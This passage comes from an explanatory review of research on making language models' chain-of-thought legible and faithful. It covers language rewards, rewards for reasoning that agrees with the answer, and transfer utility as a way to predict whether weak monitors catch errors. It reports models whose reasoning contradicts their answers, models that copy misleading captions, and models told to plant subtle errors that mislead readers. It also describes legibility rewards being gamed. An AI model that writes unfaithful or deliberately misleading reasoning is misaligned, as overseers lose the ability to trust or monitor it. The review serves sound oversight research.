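| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5B model, five languages | Gate, without the alignment reward | 50.0% → 31.7% |
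| Li and colleagues | QwQ 32B, Chinese | Blocking other languages | 5.6 points lower on MATH500, higher on Chinese exam questions |
| Qi and colleagues | 32B model, 11 languages | Opening sentence | 25.5% → 17.0% on AIME, 70.2% → 71.7% on grade-school problems |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuned model, Greek | Changing only the language of the reasoning | A difference of 1.4 points, within the noise |

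Work on Swahili adds a high score but no clear estimate of the cost. Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work in Swahili*, trained a model called Fikiria with this reward:

reward = format check × (0.25 × similarity to a Swahili solution + 0.50 × correctness)

The similarity score compares short sequences of characters and words with a reference solution. The initial check covers only the format, so a correct solution in English could still earn about 0.50, twice as much as the best possible wrong one in Swahili. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 79.2% of 250 grade-school problems, but the researchers did not train a version without the similarity score, so it is unknown how much the score reduced accuracy, if at all. Lundin and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt by Jaedong Hwang and colleagues, whose models stayed in Swahili after training, but their accuracy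 on similar problems fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%.

### Why the estimates disagree

The loss of accuracy depends partly on what the model would have done without the reward. DeepSeek's 7B model was starting to mix languages, so the reward mainly had to remove stray foreign words. Llama had switched almost entirely to English, so keeping it in Ukrainian lost all the extra accuracy that came with English. The reward has little to correct when a model stays in the user's language anyway. When Park and colleagues used the reward on a Qwen model that was already reasoning mostly in Korean, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 31.5% to 31.0%.

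The model's ability in each language also matters, and English isn't always its stronger language. On fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, QwQ did better when Li and colleagues blocked English. They attribute this to its training data, where such questions would appear mostly in Chinese. For Swahili, pretraining made a large difference. Fikiria started from a version of Qwen3-14B further pretrained on 20 African languages. Given the same subsequent training, the ordinary Qwen3-14B reached 65.6%, almost 14 points less than Fikiria. Further pretraining in a language may therefore help more than a larger reward.

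The accuracy loss is usually larger on harder problems. In the study by Qi and colleagues, the 32B model lost a third of its correct answers on AIME but none on grade-school problems. Training on harder problems can also cause a model to switch languages. Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept to Korean when Park and colleagues trained it on grade-school problems alone. After they added harder ones, only 2.1% of its words on MATH500 were Korean, and its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

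*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) found this effect in a 7B model told to reason in Swahili. On school-level problems, the model reasoned in Swahili 89.9% of the time and solved 4.5% of the problems. On harder problems, from high school and university mathematics, it reasoned in Swahili 1.9% of the time and solved 35.7%. Accuracy also rose on the harder problems in Bengali and Telugu as the model abandoned those languages. A test that reports only accuracy would make the model look better at the harder Swahili problems, without showing that it had almost stopped reasoning in Swahili.

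The prompt used by Qi and colleagues reduced accuracy less in larger models on easy problems. The smallest model's score on grade-school problems fell from 28.6% to 21.8%, while the 32B model's score rose slightly. Size helped much less on AIME, where the score of another 32B model, Skywork-OR1, fell from 44.8% to 29.6%.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the method. Blocking tokens or adding an opening sentence forces a model away from the way it learned to reason, whereas training gives it a chance to adapt. M-Thinker's alignment reward raised the small model's accuracy from 31.7% to 35.6%, and a second round of training raised it to 42.7%. Zhang and colleagues say their method almost overcomes the trade-off, because the trained model solves more problems in the user's language than the original model solved in any language. But training for correctness alone reached 50.0% after one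 round, so a substantial loss of accuracy remained.

The results for Greek suggest that models don't have to revert to English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one of their models still reasoned in Greek on 98.2% of questions after further reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy. This fits the mechanism Park and colleagues describe. The model had already learned to write almost every attempt in Greek, so there were few English attempts to reinforce, and English reasoning had no clear advantage on these questions. Teaching a model to reason in a language first may therefore work better than relying on a bonus to keep it reasoning in that language. Zhang and colleagues also began with fine-tuning, but afterwards their small model reasoned in the right language only 24% of the time, and it later collapsed.

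Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range is almost as large as the loss of accuracy that Park and colleagues measured for Ukrainian. Three runs of one model can't show how noisy the other experiments were, but small differences between single training runs deserve little weight. The largest effects, such as M-Thinker's 18 points, are harder to explain by chance.

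A scoring rule can also produce what looks like a language effect. The Greek version of Alibaba's model scored 83.3% on mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original. When the researchers counted only responses that ended with the requested answer line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. This comparison may overstate the Greek model's accuracy, because that model left out the line more often, perhaps on harder problems. Still, it suggests that much of the loss came from formatting.

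Besides lowering accuracy, reasoning in Greek can use more tokens. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models. Alibaba's model still used only a third as many tokens as it originally had in English, because its Greek reasoning contained fewer words. OpenAI's model, which had been terse in English, used 1.6 times as many in Greek.

### Fluent, wrong and unfaithful

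A language reward makes the reasoning readable to a particular user, but it doesn't depend on the content. A wrong solution in French earns the same language reward as a correct one, and stray French words can earn it too. The measure Park and colleagues used identifies words by their alphabet, so it would count a Russian solution as Ukrainian.

Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity score measures surface overlap, not whether each step is valid. Two Swahili-speaking co-authors compared Fikiria's solutions with GPT-4o's on 54 problems, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4o's overall, mostly for clearer explanations or better reasoning. When they preferred Fikiria's, it was most often for better Swahili. They often disagreed, so the evidence is weak, but it matches what the reward had trained Fikiria to do.

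M-Thinker's alignment reward comes closest to checking the content of the reasoning, since it compares intermediate results with those in an English solution. But the two can match even if neither reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that copies its answer from an answer key can earn the full reward by writing the same derivation in both languages.

The loss of accuracy suggests that the written reasoning matters to the answer in some cases. If the text only justified an answer the model had already reached, writing it in Ukrainian instead of English should have little effect on accuracy. This evidence is indirect, because changing the language may also affect how the model processes the problem internally.

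Park and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that the model reason internally and give users a short plan or explanation in their own language. The model wouldn't have to reason in a language it handles badly, but, as with a separate translator, users wouldn't see the original reasoning.

Reasoning in the user's language may also be harder for other people to read. A developer who monitors many users may want the reasoning in English, but some of the Greek models can no longer be switched to it by instruction. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos told their four released models to reason in English, the best did so 62.5% of the time and the two based on NVIDIA's models never did.

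## Rewards for reasoning that agrees with the answer

A model can write reasoning that supports one answer and then give another. Suppose it works out 36 + 59 as "6 + 9 = 15, write 5; 3 + 5 = 8; the total is 85" and then answers 95. The answer is correct, so the attempt earns the full outcome reward, and training makes the faulty reasoning more likely along with the answer. A language-consistency reward wouldn't help, because the reasoning is all in English.

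Several research teams have added a reward for reasoning that supports the model's answer. They judge whether it does by reading what the model wrote, whereas other methods alter or remove the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

### Better answers, worse reasoning

Most of this research uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images or videos. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about the position of objects in images, with a reward for format and correct answers. Over 1,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses in which the reasoning didn't support the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one response, the reasoning supported the answer "lamp", but the model gave the correct answer, "box".

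Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, found the same fault in a model that had to draw a box around an object suited to some purpose, such as holding soapy water. Outcome training made the boxes more accurate, but for 15.8% of the boxes the model newly got right, its reasoning was about a different object from the one in the box. This was 2.4 times the rate before training.

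Models can often do these tasks without any reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, replaced five models' reasoning with an uninformative sentence. On five tests, no model's accuracy fell by more than 2.3 points, and accuracy often rose. An outcome reward can therefore improve the answers on such tasks while the reasoning gets worse.

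### A bonus for reasoning that makes the answer likely

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, trained a model to watch first-person videos of everyday activities and choose the next action from a list. Their method gives correct attempts a bonus if a reference model, a slowly updated copy of the model in training, finds the answer likely after reading the reasoning. With typical settings, it works as follows:

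1. The model makes several attempts at a question. Each earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for format.
2. The reference model watches the video and reads the question and the reasoning from each correct attempt. It then gives a probability for each token of that attempt's answer. The average of these probabilities, capped at 0.95, is the attempt's score.
3. A correct attempt earns a bonus of 0.5 unless its score is more than 0.01 below the average for the correct attempts.
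4. The total rewards determine the advantages, which training uses to update the model.
5. Every 10 steps, the reference model's weights move 0.5% of the way towards those of the model in training.

Suppose three of four attempts are correct and score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30. The first two are above the three scores' average of 0.68. Leaving out the format reward, they earn 1.5 each, the third earns 1 and the wrong attempt earns 0. The third attempt's reward equals the group's average, so its advantage is zero and training doesn't reinforce it. Without the bonus, all three correct attempts would have an advantage of +0.58.

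The bonus depends on how an attempt compares with the others, so it doesn't guarantee good reasoning. If only one attempt is correct, it always earns the bonus, because its own score is the average. The reference model might also give the answer a high probability based on the video alone. Comparing attempts at the same question reduces this problem, because they all use the same video.

The test had three levels. Level 1 used the same kitchens as the training videos, level 2 used new kitchens, and level 3 added new activities such as hobbies and work. GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer.

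| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Reasoning supports answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| Outcome reward, no penalty for change | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| Bonus proportional to the probability | 56.6% | 55.5% | 50.6% | 80.3% |
| Bonus if the reference model also answers correctly | 55.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 86.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% |

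Chen and colleagues report that GRPO-CARE raises accuracy on the hardest level by 6.7 points and consistency by 24.5 points. The method adds a bonus for reasoning that agrees with the answer, but it also drops the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Dropping the penalty accounts for 4.6 points of the accuracy gain and 12.1 points of the consistency gain, so the bonus itself adds 2.1 and 12.4 points.

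The researchers suggest that the penalty makes the reasoning and the answer disagree because the reasoning is much longer. Most of the penalty therefore applies to the reasoning, which stays close to the original model's while the answer improves.

Having the reference model answer the question again from the reasoning gave the highest consistency, but lower accuracy at every level than dropping the penalty.

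### Balancing agreement against correctness

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to judge whether a response's reasoning agrees with its final answer. The classifier learned from about 90,000 responses that GPT-5 had labelled by comparing the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer. It matched GPT-5's label on 87% of new responses, but it missed about a quarter of the disagreements in mathematics. During training, the reward is the classifier's estimated probability of agreement, multiplied by a weight.

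If this reward is simply added to the outcome reward, small differences in agreement can affect training as much as differences in correctness. Suppose four attempts are all correct and have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. After normalisation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, as large as if two of the answers had been wrong. CORA normalises the two rewards separately and gives agreement a smaller weight, at most half that of correctness for the main 7-billion-parameter model. When Cao and colleagues added the rewards instead, accuracy was lower on all five tests, although agreement improved more on three of them.

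Across four models and five tests, CORA raised accuracy in 15 of the 20 combinations and lowered it in 5. The largest gain, from 51.1% to 63.4% for a small model on visual puzzles, can't be due to better agreement between reasoning and answer, because the model's reasoning contradicted or failed to support its answer in 100% of responses without CORA and 99.9% with it.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, show what the reward changed.

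| Response | Outcome reward | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning agrees | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Wrong, reasoning agrees | 30.2% | 53.8% |
| Correct, reasoning disagrees | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Wrong, reasoning disagrees | 59.2% | 29.8% |

(The paper's main results give much lower rates of disagreement for the same test, probably because they leave out responses with no clear reasoning or answer.)

Most of the new agreement was between wrong reasoning and wrong answers. These responses may still be easier to check, because a reader can look for the mistake that leads to the answer. But agreement didn't become a better sign of correctness. Answers that agreed with their reasoning were correct about 23% of the time before the change and 22% after it.

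CORA's classifier isn't given the correct answer, so a wrong answer can earn the agreement reward. Kancheti and colleagues counted agreement only when the answer was correct, as GRPO-CARE does, and compared several ways of combining the rewards. Some versions also rewarded grounding, meaning that the reasoning matches what is in the image.

| Reward | Correct answers | Reasoning doesn't support answer |
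|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Agreement and grounding, added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Agreement and grounding, multiplied | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Agreement, normalised separately | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Agreement and grounding, normalised separately | 67.2% | 1.7% |

In the versions with separate normalisation, the weight on agreement rises when the agreement rate is below 95% and falls when it is above. The accuracy gains are small, and Zhao and colleagues found in their own experiments that changing only the random seed sometimes mattered more than changing the training data. The fall in disagreement is much too large to be explained by the random seed.

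### When copying earns the reward

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter rule that gave credit for a correct answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. They call this a "faithfulness" reward but explain that they mean only agreement between the text and the answer. The rule preserved this agreement during training and, in ordinary conditions, generally raised the share of responses that were both correct and consistent.

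The researchers also wanted the model to resist misleading text. They added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the spatial and counting questions in the training data, and half of these additions were wrong. Training on this data with an outcome reward made the model much better at ignoring misleading captions. When they used the same data with the agreement rule, training became unstable and the model often copied the added text.

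In one test, the image showed carrot sticks, but the caption called them celery sticks. The model trained without the agreement rule wrote its own description of the scene and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with the rule repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks".

The researchers think the rule rewarded the model too much for copying accurate captions, though they haven't tested this explanation. Copying an accurate caption gives both a correct answer and matching reasoning. If the caption is wrong, the model has to notice the error and write a correction to earn any credit, which the base model couldn't do reliably. Most of the reward therefore came from cases where copying worked.

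A model can also avoid a mistake by giving an answer that disagrees with its reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues gave existing open models a misleading start to their reasoning, the models that kept the highest accuracy also contradicted their reasoning most often, answering correctly despite the bad reasoning. Correcting the mistake in writing would be better, but a model that can't do so may become less accurate if training makes its answers follow its reasoning.

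### Why agreement doesn't prove faithfulness

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) take agreement between reasoning and answer to its logical limit, using models that drive cars. Their model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then plans a path. They define a model as faithful if each stage depends only on the one before, so the camera image can affect the path only through the text. If someone changed the written manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the planned path would have to turn right.

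They prove that a model of this kind always produces consistent traces, assuming a perfect judge of consistency. The converse doesn't hold, because a model can plan its path directly from the image and also write a description that fits it. Similarly, Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 agrees with the answer but doesn't describe how Claude got it. *StructReward* (2026), whose reward compares the last result in the reasoning with the final answer, also warns that agreement "is not evidence that the internal reasoning is faithful".

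Even the proved direction assumes that the model uses words in their ordinary sense. A model that always steered right after writing "turn left" would depend on its text, as the definition requires, but a judge would call it inconsistent. The proof leaves out this possibility, although outcome training can change how models use words.

Under these assumptions, a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer shows that the model is unfaithful, but agreement doesn't show whether it is faithful. Training for agreement may also make contradictions less useful as a warning, because a model that reaches its answers by a shortcut can earn the reward by writing reasoning to fit them. The contradictions then disappear, but the model still uses the shortcut.

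Foutter and colleagues also trained a driving model with a reward for consistency between the image, the stages of reasoning and the path. On German roads, 61.4% of its responses were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained for path accuracy alone, but its average path error was about 4% higher. They report that the model responded better to artificial hazards, such as a falling cyclist, but the test had only 66 scenes. The model both recognised the hazard and responded properly in about five of them, compared with three for the other models.

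### Why accuracy can rise

The other legibility rewards have mostly lowered accuracy. OpenAI's checkability training lost about half of the improvement from training for correctness, and keeping Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian lowered its accuracy by more than 8 points. Rewards for agreement between reasoning and answer have produced several small gains and some losses.

One likely reason is that a reward for agreement restricts the model less. A language reward can stop a model from using the language it reasons in best, and a prover has to write for a weak verifier. A model rewarded for agreement can reason in any language or style, as long as its answer follows from the reasoning.

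Rewarding agreement can also help training distinguish good reasoning from luck. A model that guesses on a four-option question earns the full outcome reward a quarter of the time. GRPO-CARE gives more credit to correct attempts whose reasoning leads to the answer, and such reasoning is more likely to help with new questions. Its results fit this explanation, since the bonus raised accuracy slightly more on the two levels with unfamiliar videos than on level 1.

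Rewarding reasoning that agrees with the answer only works if the reasoning improves. Cao and colleagues found that when a model's reasoning and answer disagreed, the answer was more often correct, so making the answer follow the reasoning in those cases would lower accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested a reward for agreement with and without a second reward for reasoning that makes the correct answer likely. For their set of typical requests, the table shows how often the model identified the right object in its reasoning, and how often it also located that object correctly.

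| Rewards added to the outcome reward | Right object in reasoning | Right object and location |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 61.4% |
| Agreement | 83.1% | 61.2% |
| Reasoning that supports the correct answer | 85.1% | 62.3% |
| Both | 86.6% | 63.7% |

Agreement alone made things slightly worse, but it helped when training also improved the reasoning.

The gains may be smaller for text-only models. The vision model that Kancheti and colleagues started from scored 64.2% when it answered directly and 59.7% when they prompted it to reason first, so its reasoning had plenty of room to improve. On hard mathematics problems, a text model usually needs its reasoning to reach the answer, so an agreement reward has fewer lucky answers to filter out. The 2026 version of *GRPO-CARE* reports that the benefits extend to language-only reasoning tests, but those models also learned from videos.

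## Measuring legibility by what a weaker reader can do with the text

A reward for agreement checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, not whether a reader can follow it. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually estimate legibility by asking a judge model to rate the text, counting a verifier's mistakes, or counting words and repetition. A newer measure, transfer utility, is how accurately a weaker model answers when given part of a stronger model's reasoning.

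These measures can give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored almost 100% for legibility when rated by a judge model but came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility.

### A judge's rating

Emmons and colleagues had a strong model grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and again for coverage. Their prompt includes graded example answers to a simple question about the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and all of them give the correct answer, 5.

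| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| A swim in a lake, with clouds shaped like 3² + 4² and then 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the last step, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of Pythagoras's theorem | 4 | 3 |
| A full derivation, then a made-up "law of triangles" that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks even though its final calculation contradicts the answer. Emmons and colleagues wanted to know only whether the reasoning needed for a correct answer was visible, so the judge ignores incorrect steps. It also skips every response with a wrong answer, which means the scores don't measure whether a reader would notice a mistake.

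The judge reliably detects severely damaged reasoning. When the researchers encoded good reasoning or replaced its words with nonsense, the legibility score fell to 50% or less. When they deleted steps, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high. However, real models score so close to the maximum that the scores barely distinguish them. Emmons and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge's ability determines which steps a model can leave out and still get full marks.

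Other researchers have changed the form of the rating. *CLORE* (2026) asks three commercial models what percentage of a response is illegible or irrelevant and averages their estimates, so the result depends less on any single judge. *ReFIne* (2025) asks a judge which of two solutions is easier to follow. This comparison can separate two texts that would both score 4 out of 4, but it doesn't show whether either is clear enough.

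Both prompts tell the judge to ignore correctness, so a fluent wrong solution can score well. Kim and Lee instruct their sneaky translator to write such solutions, which look "highly legible, coherent, and detailed" but reach the wrong answer.

### A verifier's mistakes

Kirchner and colleagues judge checkability by the verifier's accuracy, which falls when a wrong solution fools the verifier. A test has to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected solutions separately. If 90% of the solutions are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but never catches an error.

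A capable verifier can still do well on unclear reasoning by solving the problem itself. Its score also depends on which wrong solutions the researchers use. Roytburg and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, check GPT-OSS-120B's mathematical reasoning. Phi-3-Mini caught 77% of the errors that another model had planted, but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's own wrong solutions. Some of this gap may be because GPT-OSS-120B's own failures were on harder problems.

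### Length and repetition

Counting takes fewer resources than either method. Roytburg and colleagues counted tokens and sentences, and marked a sentence as redundant if its meaning was very similar to an earlier one's. They also had a model count how often the reasoning switched approaches. Two people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the model about which texts switched more often, but not about the exact number of switches.

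These counts reward brevity. Short reasoning saves a reader time, but the counts don't distinguish between omitting padding and omitting a necessary step. Roytburg and colleagues point out that "the answer is 5" would get a perfect score on all of them.

### How transfer utility works

Transfer utility tests whether the reasoning contains enough for a weaker model to continue from it:

1. Researchers take a strong model's reasoning on problems it solved correctly.
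2. They cut each chain of thought after every third sentence, which produces a series of longer and longer openings, or prefixes.
3. A weak model receives the problem and one prefix, and continues the reasoning for up to 1,024 tokens. If it doesn't give an answer, a further prompt makes it do so.
4. The researchers plot the weak model's accuracy against the percentage of the reasoning it received, in steps of 2%.

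Roytburg and colleagues summarise the resulting curve with two numbers. First-order transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy over all the points on the curve. Second-order transfer utility measures evenness, or how widely the moments of success are spread. Let h(x) be the share of problems that the weak model first gets right at point x, leaving out those it never gets right:

evenness = −sum of h(x) × ln h(x), divided by ln(number of points)

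Suppose a curve has only five points, and once the weak model answers a question correctly, it also answers it correctly at every later point. The table shows the weak model's accuracy when it is given reasoning from each of three strong models.

| Strong model | 20% of text | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
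| Late | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 24% | 31% |
| Early | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 31% |

With the steady model, a fifth of the problems become solvable at each point, the most even spread possible. With the late model, 20% become solvable at the fourth point and 80% at the fifth. Its sum is 0.2 × ln 5 + 0.8 × ln 1.25 = 0.50, and dividing by ln 5, or 1.61, gives 0.31.

The early model has the highest average, perhaps because it explains the key idea immediately or because it just states the answer. Evenness is meant to penalize just stating the answer, but it is equally low in both cases.

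### Whether the best models are the least legible

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 chains of thought, one from each of 12 open-weight models on each of 7,033 problems. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the LSAT (logic puzzles from the American law school admission test). The weak models were Phi-3-Mini and the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B. In the table, a rank of 1 means the shortest text, the highest average or the greatest evenness.

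| Model | Accuracy | Brevity rank | Transfer utility rank | Evenness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
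| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 | 2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. This describes OpenAI's two models fairly well, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility. Magistral-Small, which ranks lowest for transfer utility, is only seventh in accuracy.

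The paper also reports a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, where −1 would mean that transfer utility always fell as accuracy rose. The correlation covers 36 points, one for each of the 12 models on each of the three datasets. Much of it comes from differences between the datasets. The strong models were most accurate on MATH, where the weak models did worst, and least accurate on GPQA, where the weak models did best and could guess from four options. Within each dataset, the correlations calculated from the paper's figures are only about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is clearly different from zero.

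The choice of problems may also have helped the less accurate models. The paper says in one place that it used only problems that all 12 models solved, but elsewhere it describes using, for each model, every problem it solved. In the second case, less accurate models would be tested on easier sets, which would raise their transfer utility. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may also have lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length.

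The evidence shows that a very accurate model can write reasoning that weak models struggle to continue, but it doesn't show that greater accuracy makes reasoning less legible.

### Length and leaked answers

Transfer utility correlates with length at +0.68 and evenness at −0.91, so evenness adds little information beyond a word count. Part of the reason may be that longer reasoning has more prefixes, which give a weak model more chances to guess correctly near the start.

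Length doesn't fully explain transfer utility. After Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the new ranking still correlated with the original at +0.73 across all 36 points. But within MATH and GPQA, the correlations were only +0.41 and +0.44, so length accounts for much of the ranking there.

A prefix that already states the answer also makes the weak model's task much easier. When the researchers left out such prefixes, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT. OpenReasoning-32B then came first on all three. Most other models changed rank less, so the problem mainly affects the model at the top of the original ranking.

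In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models prefixes of solutions to AIME competition problems and found that leaked answers matter most when the models have to answer immediately. In that case, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. When the models could keep reasoning, 88% came before that point. Roytburg and colleagues let their weak models keep reasoning, which makes simple copying less likely.

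On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Cheng and colleagues found that 64.4% of the weaker models' first correct answers came before the text stated the answer, even when the models had to answer immediately. The models' curves also differed from the start, because some already knew more than others. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect the reader's knowledge more than the text's legibility. Researchers can compare strong models fairly by using the same weak model for all of them, but scores from different weak models aren't comparable.

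### Predicting whether a weak monitor will succeed

Helping a weak model finish a problem is different from helping it find a mistake, so Roytburg and colleagues asked Phi-3-Mini to read complete chains of thought and say whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the incorrect chains were genuine failures by the models that wrote them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error in the others.

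The table shows the correlation between transfer utility and the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of wrong reasoning the monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were justified. A monitor that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Problems | Errors | Monitor's balanced accuracy | Correlation with F1 | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Planted | 86.5% | +0.85 | +0.75 |
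| Mathematics | Natural | 79.3% | +0.81 | +0.58 |
| Logic | Planted | 64.6% | +0.66 | +0.48 |
| Logic | Natural | 83.0% | +0.59 | +0.08 |
| Science | Planted | 56.9% | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| Science | Natural | 54.2% | −0.71 | −0.44 |

Transfer utility was a good predictor in mathematics, where a monitor can recheck each step from the text. For planted errors in logic, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with catching more errors. In science, transfer utility had no predictive value after the adjustment for length. Checking science questions often requires facts that the monitor lacks, and Phi-3-Mini did little better than guessing.

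Even in mathematics, the result depends on the monitor. With the larger OLMo-3-7B, the correlation was +0.84 for planted errors but only +0.14 for natural ones. With Llama-3.2-1B, which did no better than chance, it was −0.61 for planted errors. The comparison also leaves out one of the 12 models, OpenReasoning-32B. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to monitor.

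*Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) separately measures how easily bad reasoning misleads a reader, which transfer utility also doesn't capture. Four models solved problems and were then told to rewrite their own reasoning with a subtle, fatal error. On grade-school mathematics, other models that read the normal reasoning reached the same conclusion as the writer about 98% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-14B and 99% for Phi4-Reasoning. DeepSeek's corrupted reasoning misled them on 15% of the questions they could otherwise answer, while Phi4's misled them on 77%. Phi4 may simply have been better at following the instruction to deceive. Among the corrupted texts on which all the annotators agreed, about a quarter were also incoherent, so some readers may have been confused instead of persuaded.

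### What reward models prefer

Roytburg and colleagues also tested three reward models, two that score whole responses and one that scores individual steps. On 1,761 problems that all 12 strong models had solved, the correlations between these scores and transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to −0.05. Training with these reward models would therefore do little to directly reward reasoning that a weaker model can use.

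The scores from Skywork's reward model did correlate with evenness on the same problems, at +0.44. Because evenness is closely tied to length, this may partly be because the model gives shorter reasoning higher scores.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on who will read the reasoning and what they need to do with it.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing nonsense or language switches after a change in training | A judge's rating | Have people read samples of the low-scoring text |
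| Finding out whether a supervisor can catch errors | Verifier accuracy | Include both natural and deliberately deceptive errors |
| Reducing cost and reading time | Length and repetition | Check that necessary steps remain |
| Handing unfinished work to a weaker model | Transfer utility with that model | Leave out prefixes that state the answer |

None of these measures replaces a test with people if people are the intended readers. Roytburg and colleagues have not tested whether text with high transfer utility is easier for people to understand.

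### When the measure becomes the reward

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, turned a measure much like transfer utility into a training reward. The model in training writes a solution, a program cuts it at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length, and a smaller, frozen model tries to finish it. Leaving out a reward for format:

reward = 0.1 × model's own answer is correct + 1 × smaller model's answer is correct

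A solution with a wrong final answer can therefore receive ten times the reward of a correct one, if the smaller model can finish the first correctly but not the second.

The effect on accuracy varied by model. Compared with an outcome reward, the new reward raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems from 76.2% to 77.0%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.0%, although the most common answer among 64 attempts was correct 63.4% of the time, up from 59.8%.

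Lee and colleagues report that the trained Qwen model's reasoning also became easier for a smaller model to continue. But the same smaller model had provided the reward during training, so the result doesn't show that other readers would benefit. The Qwen model could have learned what suits that particular reader. It could also have learned to state its answer in the first 30% of the text, which is never cut, and this would raise the reader's accuracy even if the explanation got no clearer.

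A model trained on any legibility measure can learn to raise its score without becoming more legible. If it is rewarded for brevity, it can drop necessary steps, and if it is rewarded by a judge, it can learn the style the judge scores highly. Emmons and colleagues cite Goodhart's law in advising against training on their scores. Developers who train on a legibility measure need to test the result with a reader that wasn't used in training.

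## Whether legible reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A solution can do well on every measure of legibility without describing how the model reached its answer. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to check the answer, but one who wants to know why the model gave it needs reasoning that is faithful, or that at least mentions the influence they are looking for.

### Checking an answer and checking a motive

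Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which tries to describe a model's actual reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct. They consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high. They compare legible solutions to written court opinions. A well-argued opinion lets other judges check a ruling against the law, but it wouldn't reveal that the judge had taken a bribe.

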